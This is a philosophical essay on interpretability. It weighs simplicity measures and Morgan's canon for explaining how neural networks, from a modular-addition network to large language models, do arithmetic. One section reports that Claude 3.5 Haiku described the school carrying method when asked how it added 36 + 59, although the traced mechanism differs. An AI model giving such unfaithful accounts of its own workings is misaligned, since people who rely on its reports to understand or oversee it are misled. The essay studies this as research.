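Choosing the pairs at random is safer than picking them by hand. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues describe a simulation in which scientists with flawed models learned more from random experiments than from experiments designed around those models. An observer picking pairs by hand could easily miss the ones a network gets wrong, such as pairs of nearly opposite numbers in a Pizza network with only one circle.

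Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give a classroom version of this test in *Deflating Deflationism*. A tutor thinks that a student understands arithmetic, then learns that the student does no better than chance on other teachers' tests. Perhaps the tutor had been reusing questions and the student had memorized the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues add that it is hard to say how new a question must be for such a test. In modular addition, if a network was trained on a + b, then b + a is a new question only if the network distinguishes the two orders.

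If the network trained on all 12,769 pairs, no unseen pairs remain to test it on. A complete lookup table would then be a small version of Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that imitates intelligence by looking up every response. We could distinguish a lookup table from a network that calculates only by examining the network's internal workings.

A right answer on an unseen pair shows that the network has a generalizing solution, but not that this solution produced a particular training answer, because a network can contain both a generalizing and a memorizing solution. To find out which one produced the answer, researchers have to remove one and see whether the answer changes.

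### The middle of training

At epoch 5,000, the network in the running example answers its training pairs correctly but still does poorly on unseen ones. The rise in excluded loss shows that by then it increasingly relies on the Fourier solution for its training pairs. The explanation "it only looks answers up" is therefore wrong about those pairs, even though it seems to fit the network's accuracy.

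The network can have a generalizing solution even if it fails on unseen pairs. To infer otherwise from the failure is to use what Grzankowski and colleagues call the robustness strategy, which says that if a system fails at a task for which some capacity would be enough, we should doubt that it has the capacity. They warn that this inference is good only if no equally good explanation of the failure leaves the capacity in place. Interference between mechanisms is one such explanation, and it clearly applies to this network, whose memorizing part still outweighs the Fourier part on most unseen pairs.

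Failure on unseen pairs rules out a network that only generalizes. The network could still be only memorizing, or doing both. Accuracy can't distinguish these two cases, but the full list of logits might. On unseen pairs, a pure lookup table should rank the right answer around 57th out of 113 on average. It might do slightly worse, because training pairs that share a number with the unseen pair in the same position have other answers. If the right answer regularly ranked 20th, the network would have to contain something besides the table. Researchers couldn't confirm at that point in training that this was the Fourier solution by removing its key frequencies, because they identify those frequencies from the fully trained network.

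An observer who has only the accuracy figures at epoch 5,000 must therefore decide what to believe until better evidence arrives. In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick distinguishes two versions of the canon. Under what he calls the Conservative Canon, the observer accepts the lower explanation for now, while under the Restraining Canon the observer only refrains from accepting the higher one. Sober reads Morgan as denying that the higher process is present, but Fitzpatrick finds that Morgan sometimes denied it and sometimes only withheld judgement.

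The Conservative Canon leads to a false conclusion here, whichever way the observer ranks the solutions. If rote learning ranks lower, as psychologists usually assume, the observer wrongly concludes at epoch 5,000 that the network only memorizes. If the solution with the smaller norm ranks lower, the error comes at epoch 1,400. The network then answers its training pairs largely from memory, but an observer who had seen only those answers would conclude that it was using the generalizing solution, which has barely begun to form. Weight norm helps predict which solution training will eventually favour, but the network may be using a different one now.

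When the evidence doesn't favour either explanation, a researcher can avoid both errors by withholding judgement. Fitzpatrick makes the same point about animals. People defend the canon as a protection against crediting animals with too much, but defaulting to the lower explanation makes them more likely to credit animals with too little.

### Unanimity and majority

Suppose an observer has only the training answers, but knows from research on similar networks how the two solutions rank. One cautious rule is to accept a verdict only if all four measures agree. In the running example, they all rank the generalizing solution lower if the observer compares the description lengths of explanations, counts stored answers, and compares the network with a person who recalls practised sums. If the observer counts kinds of intermediate quantity instead of stored answers, the measures disagree and the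 observer reaches no verdict. The observer would also reach no verdict under a stricter rule that required agreement for every reasonable choice of unit, which is acceptable if the observer can wait for better evidence.

A majority vote gives a verdict more often, but the choice of units can change the result. The table below shows the vote for the running example and for a network with 400 training pairs. Description length here means the length of an explanation from which someone could derive the answers.

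| Unit for representations | Comparison with people | 3,830 pairs | 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Practised recall | Generalizing, 4–0 | Generalizing, 3–1 |
| Stored answers | Steps | Generalizing, 3–1 | Tie, 2–2 |
| Kinds of quantity | Practised recall | Generalizing, 3–1 | Tie, 2–2 |
| Kinds of quantity | Steps | Tie, 2–2 | Memorizing, 3–1 |

With 400 pairs, an observer's choices can produce a clear majority for either solution without any change in the network. With 3,830 pairs, they can produce a tie, but a majority for memorizing would take a further change, such as accepting "it looks the answer up" as a complete explanation.

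A vote also wrongly assumes that the measures are independent. A network with few key frequencies needs few internal dimensions, and its weight tables compress well for the same reason. If the observer counts dimensions and compresses weights, the small number of key frequencies determines two of the four votes. Splitting a measure into several versions also adds votes. If every row in the table of verdicts had a vote, generalizing would win six to three with one abstention, but adding more versions of any measure could change that score.

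### Choosing a measure for a purpose

It makes more sense to choose the measure that suits the ranking's purpose. Dubova and colleagues argue that preferring simple scientific models helps with some goals and hinders others. They also distinguish two kinds of simplicity. A model has parsimony by constraints if it could fit only a narrow range of possible data, and parsimony by components if it has few meaningful parts.

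The two kinds of simplicity rank the explanations of modular addition in opposite orders. "The network memorized its answers" is simpler by components because it has few parts, but it would fit any of the 113^3,830 possible sets of answers to the 3,830 training pairs. The Fourier explanation of generalizing has more parts, but it is simpler by constraints because it fits only the true sums. Dubova and colleagues give quantum electrodynamics as an example of the same split, because it has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions.

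They also point out that researchers must decide whether to measure a model's simplicity before or after fitting it to data. Before training, the network has the same 200,000 or more weights whichever solution it will learn, so the number of weights can't rank the solutions. Only measures of the trained network or of explanations can rank them.

Different purposes call for different measures:

- To predict which solution will survive training with weight decay, an observer should use weight norm. The generalizing solution is lower with 3,830 pairs and the memorizing one with 400.
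- To give someone the shortest means of working out the network's answers, the observer should use the length of the explanation. The generalizing solution is lower once there are more than about 95 pairs.
- To find the smallest part of the network that researchers could remove to disable a solution, the observer should count internal dimensions. The generalizing solution is lower if it uses few frequencies.
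- To avoid crediting the network with more kinds of process than its training answers require, the observer should count kinds of intermediate quantity. The memorizing solution is lower.

These verdicts do not contradict one another, because each applies to a different purpose. The method's weakness is that an observer can choose a purpose to get the verdict they want, so they should state the purpose before seeing the rankings.

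A simple solution is not always the easiest to understand. Dubova and colleagues mention a model of working memory that is hard to interpret neuron by neuron but informative at the level of brain areas. Similarly, the 433 single-frequency neurons in the running example make sense once researchers group them by frequency.

### When a lower explanation is more likely to be true

None of those purposes is to find out which solution produced a given answer. To find that out, the observer needs a reason to think the lower explanation is more likely to be true. Fitzpatrick doubts that simplicity alone is such a reason. He is sympathetic to Sober's claim that when simplicity seems to play a legitimate part in science, the justification usually comes from some other consideration.

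Weight decay supports using weight norm to rank the solutions, because it tends to leave the more efficient one in place. A low number of kinds of intermediate quantity has no such support, since no known feature of training penalizes a network for having more kinds. So when the two measures disagree about a network fully trained on 3,830 pairs, an observer who wants the truth should rely more on the norm.

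The same reasoning can settle conflicts in the study of animals. When psychologists call one explanation simpler, they may really mean that it is more plausible given some background theory. If so, they can compare the background theories. Without this step, they have many standards of simplicity to choose from. Fitzpatrick points out that explaining behavior by associative learning may require more assumptions about an animal's past than explaining it by a more sophisticated kind of learning. Similarly, if the network gives 37 for 100 + 50, the memorizing explanation requires that 100 + 50 or 50 + 100 was in the training set, while the generalizing explanation doesn't.

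Some defenders of the canon argue that lower processes are more common in nature, and so more probable before anyone looks at the behaviour. Fitzpatrick replies that nobody knows how common some higher processes are, and that metacognition, the ability to think about one's own thinking, might turn out to be widespread. He accepts that facts about a species can make a process improbable. For example, a fruit fly's tiny brain makes metacognition improbable. The comparable facts about a network are the size of its training set, its weight decay and the length of its training. Memorizing would be the better guess if Nanda and colleagues' network had stopped training at epoch 1,400, but generalizing is the better guess after 40,000 epochs.

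In 2008 Fitzpatrick proposed replacing Morgan's canon with a principle he calls Evidentialism, under which we choose between explanations by the weight of the evidence and don't prefer the lower one by default. An observer who has seen only a network's correct training answers would then have to say that those answers don't show which solution the network uses.

A defender of the canon could reply that people sometimes have to act before they have more evidence. Suppose someone must decide whether to rely on the network for new sums. Trusting a network that only memorizes would produce wrong answers almost every time, while distrusting one that generalizes would only add the work of checking. Assuming the worst is sensible here because misplaced trust would do more harm than misplaced distrust. The person can take this precaution without believing that the network memorizes, and if misplaced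 distrust would do more harm, they should act as if the network generalizes.

### Using a lower explanation to dismiss a higher one

People often offer a lower-level explanation to show that a higher-level one is unnecessary, such as saying that a language model only predicts the next word. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, this argument works only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the lower-level explanation is the better one.

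"It only multiplies matrices" fails the first condition for the modular-addition network. Both solutions work largely by multiplying matrices, so the statement is no reason to reject either. "It only looks answers up" competes with the Fourier explanation because it implies that the network will fail on most unseen pairs. Grzankowski and colleagues draw the same distinction for tests of whether a language model can track what other people believe. A model that predicts words could have a general ability or could be matching superficial patterns. Only the pattern-matching hypothesis predicts that small changes to the test will make the model fail.

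As for the second condition, debunkers usually claim that their explanation is better because it is simpler. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity settles the question only if all else is equal, and that a more complicated explanation may be worth having if it predicts more. The two solutions predict the same answers on the training pairs, so an observer who saw only those pairs could choose the simpler explanation if they had a reason to treat simplicity as evidence. A few unseen pairs would give one explanation more support, making it the better one even if it was more complicated.

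### Compactness as a sign of understanding

Psychologists who treat the canon as a rule of simplicity expect the simpler process to be the less impressive one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* takes nearly the opposite view. It divides understanding into three tiers, from lowest to highest: recognizing the same thing under different descriptions, connecting things into facts, and finding a principle that unifies many facts. It places the Fourier solution in the highest tier, called principled understanding, because the solution relies on true geometric identities, replaces a collection of memorized cases with one procedure, and gives correct answers to new sums.

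In this account, compression is part of the achievement, so the generalizing solution ranks higher because it is compact, even though its compactness often makes it rank lower by weight norm and description length. An observer who applied the canon with either of those measures would credit the running example with principled understanding because that would be the lower explanation.

The two orders are compatible because weight norm and description length measure how complex a solution is, while the tiers rank what it achieves. It would be a mistake to infer that the network does not understand addition because the explanation of its answers ranks lower by norm. *Mechanistic Indicators* uses both senses of simplicity. It calls the view that language models understand nothing the most parsimonious, which is true if we count the abilities we attribute to them. Later it notes that grokking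 usually makes a network less complex, which is true if we measure the network's description length.

Neither compactness nor accuracy on every pair would be enough by itself for principled understanding. A lookup table with all 12,769 answers gets every sum right without any principle. With 400 training pairs, the memorizing solution has the smaller norm, but nobody would say it understands addition better. The case for putting the Fourier solution in the highest tier depends on it having both properties and on the evidence that the network uses the circles.

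*Mechanistic Indicators* also limits its claim about the network to crystallized understanding, which became fixed when training ended. The Fourier solution is not evidence of fluid understanding, the ability to work out a new principle when faced with a new kind of problem.

### Whether the measures rank only mechanisms

Morgan's canon concerns psychological processes, so a critic could object that these measures rank the underlying machinery instead. One explanation of a dog's behaviour isn't psychologically lower than another just because it requires less brain tissue.

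The objection is right about weight norm, compressed weights and neuron counts. "It adds by rotating" remains just as good an explanation when researchers change a network's norm or neuron count. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a psychological explanation and a neural explanation of the same behaviour can both be true. If so, ranking neural mechanisms doesn't automatically rank the psychological explanations.

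The objection doesn't apply to the other comparisons. Someone can compare two explanations by their length, the kinds of quantity they involve, or their similarity to human calculation without knowing any of the network's weights. These comparisons rank explanations of how the network gets its answers, which is closer to what Morgan had in mind.

Measures of the mechanism are still useful as evidence. An observer could use weight norm to judge which explanation is more likely to be true, "it recalls the answer" or "it calculates the answer", and use another measure to judge which is lower.

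### Whether either solution is psychological

A more basic objection is that a one-layer network has no psychology, so asking whether it uses a higher or a lower faculty makes no more sense than asking the same of a pocket calculator doing addition.

One reply is that psychologists usually define mental states by what those states do. Fitzpatrick compares this with how physicists define the Higgs boson by its causal role, and argues that researchers shouldn't rule out mental processes in animals before they investigate. By such a definition, the angle for 100 might count as a representation, because it carries information about which number the network received, and the network's answers get worse if researchers remove the directions that hold the angles.

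But a network can have a representation without having a belief or a thought. Grzankowski and colleagues defend "lean" mental kinds, states that lack much of what human mental states have but are still mental. Their example is a minimal belief, an internal state that has content and plays the usual causal role of a belief. In everyday psychology, part of that role is to combine with desires to produce action, and the modular-addition network has nothing that resembles a desire. Their argument also starts from the widespread habit of attributing mental states to chatbots, and people don't commonly attribute them to networks that add modulo 113. It therefore gives little support for calling either solution mental.

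The objection should therefore stand for this network, and the word "understanding" in *Mechanistic Indicators* is safest read as a description of what the Fourier solution does. The ranking doesn't depend on settling the matter, because an observer can still ask which of the two sufficient explanations for a training answer has the smaller norm, the shorter description or the fewer parts. The objection most weakens likeness to human thinking as a measure. If the network has no mental processes, "recall" means only that it retrieves a stored answer, as a calculator's memory key does, so the comparison with practised human recall is weak. The steps can still be compared, because rotation round a circle is the same operation whether a child, a clock or a network performs it.

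## Trying the ranking on arithmetic in language models

Many language models trained on general text can add two-digit numbers. Researchers who have looked inside these models have found many partial mechanisms working in parallel, rather than one memorizing solution and one generalizing solution, and they describe these mechanisms in different ways. This makes the first step of the ranking procedure, identifying the solutions, difficult.

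### Clocks with decimal periods

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock algorithm in three models with 6 to 8 billion weights. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

All three models represent a number as a point on a kind of helix. The helix combines a line, along which numbers grow, with four circles, on which they repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To find out whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching, which here meant copying internal states between runs on sums that differed in one number. Copying the whole state for that number raised the logit of the matching answer by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Copying only the nine quantities of the helix raised it by 7.21, about 86% as much.

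These are the scores of four candidate answers to 36 + 59 if each circle works like a clock face in the running example:

| Period | 95 (right) | 94 | 85 | 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 1.12 | 3.81 | 4 |

The short periods count against 94, which has the wrong last digit, and the period of 100 counts against 85. All four periods divide 100, so no circle separates 95 from 195. The model needs something else to tell them apart, such as the straight line.

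GPT-J can complete 80% of the sums in the test with about 1% of its neurons. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted lines and waves, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance with the real inputs. They could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. The helix for the sum explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark say the Clock may be one of several methods.

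Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting their outputs to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that layer left accuracy at 86%, and most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons therefore account for most of layer 18's contribution to addition, but this test leaves all the other layers in place.

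The same neurons help Llama answer questions such as which month is six months after August. Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle and could simply rotate by six. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of its state into an ordinary sum, Llama tended to answer 14, and sometimes 114, as one would expect if all its circles have periods that divide 100. Although Llama can answer such questions about months, it was surprisingly unable to do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24.

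### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already given a different description in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and concluded that the models use neither a general algorithm nor memorized answers. In their account, each important neuron follows a simple rule. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. The combined effect of many such neurons is to give the right answer the highest logit.

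In Llama3-8B, the parts of the network that Nikankin and colleagues identified account for 96% of the correct answer's logit, on a scale where replacing every part with its average activity scores zero. This shows where the computation happens, but the evidence that it consists of heuristics comes from individual neurons. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule, though from a list that Nikankin and colleagues wrote. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, so other neurons evidently made up for much of the loss.

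The account explains errors less well. Problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, so the errors did not come from a shortage of heuristics. The neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on the problems the model got wrong, but this comparison used only 50 problems of each kind.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training and found no sign of grokking. The heuristics built up gradually, and the model depended on them at every stage tested. But the earliest stage they tested was step 23,000, when the model was already good at arithmetic, so it could have gone through a period of memorizing before then.

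The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron with a period of 2 responds to whether the sum is odd or even, and parity is both a Fourier feature and a heuristic. When Feucht and colleagues removed two such neurons from Llama, its probability shifted to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. A rule about a range, such as 150 to 180, is less natural to describe with circles. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

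### Tracing 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, computes a single sum. They trained a replacement for the model's neurons, made of 30 million units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, they mapped which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

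For 36 + 59, the map has two main paths:

- **Approximate size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Neither path gives the answer alone, because twenty possible sums end in 5, from 5 to 195, and many numbers are near 92. Together they give 95, the sum ending in 5 that is closest to 92. It is 3 away, and the next closest, 85, is 7 away. The model doesn't need to carry a 1 as a separate step, because the approximate size already puts the answer in the nineties.

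The last-digit path works like the addition table that children memorize. Its feature for adding 6 and 9 applies to 200 of the 10,000 sums, counting both orders, and the model also uses it outside arithmetic exercises. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, this feature helps predict the year 1995, because the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

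*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found the same types of feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's own neurons, so these features are probably not a product of Anthropic's replacement units. But Lindsey and colleagues give no figure for how much of Haiku's addition the two paths explain. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

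### The method the model describes

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it got 95. Its answer described adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. This is the method taught in school, but it does not match the paths they found. They repeated the trace on the longer prompt and found the same features.

Their explanation is that the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training shaped the mechanism that adds without requiring the model to describe it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues more generally that a model computes an explanation after the answer, and that this later computation isn't guaranteed to use whatever produced the answer.

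*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, does so through internal processes rather than by reading earlier output, and comes from a representation of that state. Haiku's reply fails on accuracy, unless the trace missed a carrying mechanism. If Haiku had carried the 1, the reply would have been accurate, but it might still have been a textbook phrase that didn't depend on how the model added. To test for a causal link, researchers would have to change how the model adds and see whether its explanation changes too.

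An observer who relied on the reply would choose the most human-like of the available explanations for the model's behavior. Morgan's canon, read as a guard against anthropomorphism, is a better guide here.

### Whether language models carry

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes 46 small transformers trained only on arithmetic with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Many learned exact methods that track carries and reached more than 99.999% accuracy. Their training data included extra examples of long chains of carries because earlier versions had failed on such chains.

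The evidence from general language models is mixed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, searches for an internal carry variable in two-digit addition and concludes that the models may not have one. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), experiments that altered one digit of an answer suggest that models compute each digit largely separately and handle carries by some other mechanism.

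Longer sums provide the best evidence for something like carrying. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leading digit first, so it has to account for carries from digits it has not yet written. They propose that it estimates a continuous quantity and rounds it down to get the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, for instance, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11. The quantity passed to the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which gives a carry of 1. If the quantity is close to a whole number, a little noise can change the carry and make the digit wrong by one.

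Errors of this kind are common, and the model's internal states vary smoothly with the proposed quantity. Both observations are weaker evidence than removing a mechanism and watching the answer change. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) acknowledges the same weakness in its study of Llama. Still, the mismatch in Haiku's reply about 36 + 59 does not show that language models never carry when they add.

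### Running the procedure on 36 + 59

The parts to identify are the size path and the last-digit path, which researchers can partly separate. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. But when they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, Haiku answered 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

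The two paths are parts of one explanation, so even separating them cleanly would not produce two solutions to rank. An observer can instead compare that explanation with two others: that Haiku recalls the answer to 36 + 59 as a stored fact, or that it carries the 1, as described in its reply.

Weight norm cannot rank these three explanations. Anthropic has not published Haiku's weights. In an open model such as Llama, researchers could add up the squared weights of the 28 neurons, but the model also uses those neurons for questions about months and hours, and they depend on the layers before them. Comparing efficiency requires networks that each add by only one method and produce equal logits, and nobody has trained such a set of language models.

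**Description length** applies only to the explanations. A list of all 10,000 sums takes about 76,400 bits. The school method needs a table of 100 one-digit sums, about 425 bits, and a short rule for carrying. The last-digit path needs about 330 bits for its table, but nobody has specified the size path precisely enough to encode it. If the size path needs more than a short formula, the school method is the shortest explanation, and an observer who preferred the shortest would choose it even though the trace contradicts it.

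The **number of representations** depends on how researchers count them. They have identified 28 important neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 3,200 across 16 layers of Llama3-8B and 4,587 in GPT-J. If we count kinds of intermediate quantity instead, recalling a stored fact needs none. The two paths need two (a rough size and a last digit) and carrying needs two (a column sum and a carry), so those explanations tie.

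**Likeness to human thinking** is the easiest measure to apply. Carrying matches, step by step, the method people learn at school. The two paths use the same memorized one-digit table as carrying but not the same order of steps, so they rank lower. Recall is harder to rank because its likeness to human thinking depends on how well a person knows the sum.

### What modular addition leaves out

Unlike in the modular-addition network, removing a mechanism from a language model may change little, because others compensate. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that this is typical: several combinations of mechanisms can each be enough for a task, so no single mechanism need be indispensable. A right answer therefore doesn't show that a sound mechanism produced it, and a model may have a sound mechanism but still answer wrongly because others outweighed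 it. Llama provides an example of such wrong answers. On questions about months that it got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, Feucht and colleagues could still recover the correct sum (here 10 + 20 = 30) in 63% of their interventions.

The definitions of memorizing and generalizing also rely on a fixed list of training sums, which a language model doesn't have. Its training text contains sums in exercises, tables, measurements and dates. If Haiku's training text included the *Polymer* citation, it is unclear whether that counts as having seen 36 + 59. Choosing very long numbers almost guarantees that a sum is new, but success on long sums would not show how the model answers short ones. Without the list, an observer also cannot work out a critical dataset size.

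Finally, researchers have no agreed test of full success. They can check the modular-addition network on every possible sum, but ordinary addition has infinitely many. Llama's accuracy was 98% on numbers below 100 and 82% on questions about months, but there is no agreed accuracy at which a model counts as having learned to add. The scores for explanations are also hard to compare because they measure different things. The 96% from Nikankin and colleagues measures a logit, the 75% from Kantamneni and Tegmark measures performance with fitted neuron inputs, and the 86% from Feucht and colleagues measures accuracy after changes to one layer. The first two also leave out every problem the model got wrong, where an incomplete explanation would be most likely to fail.
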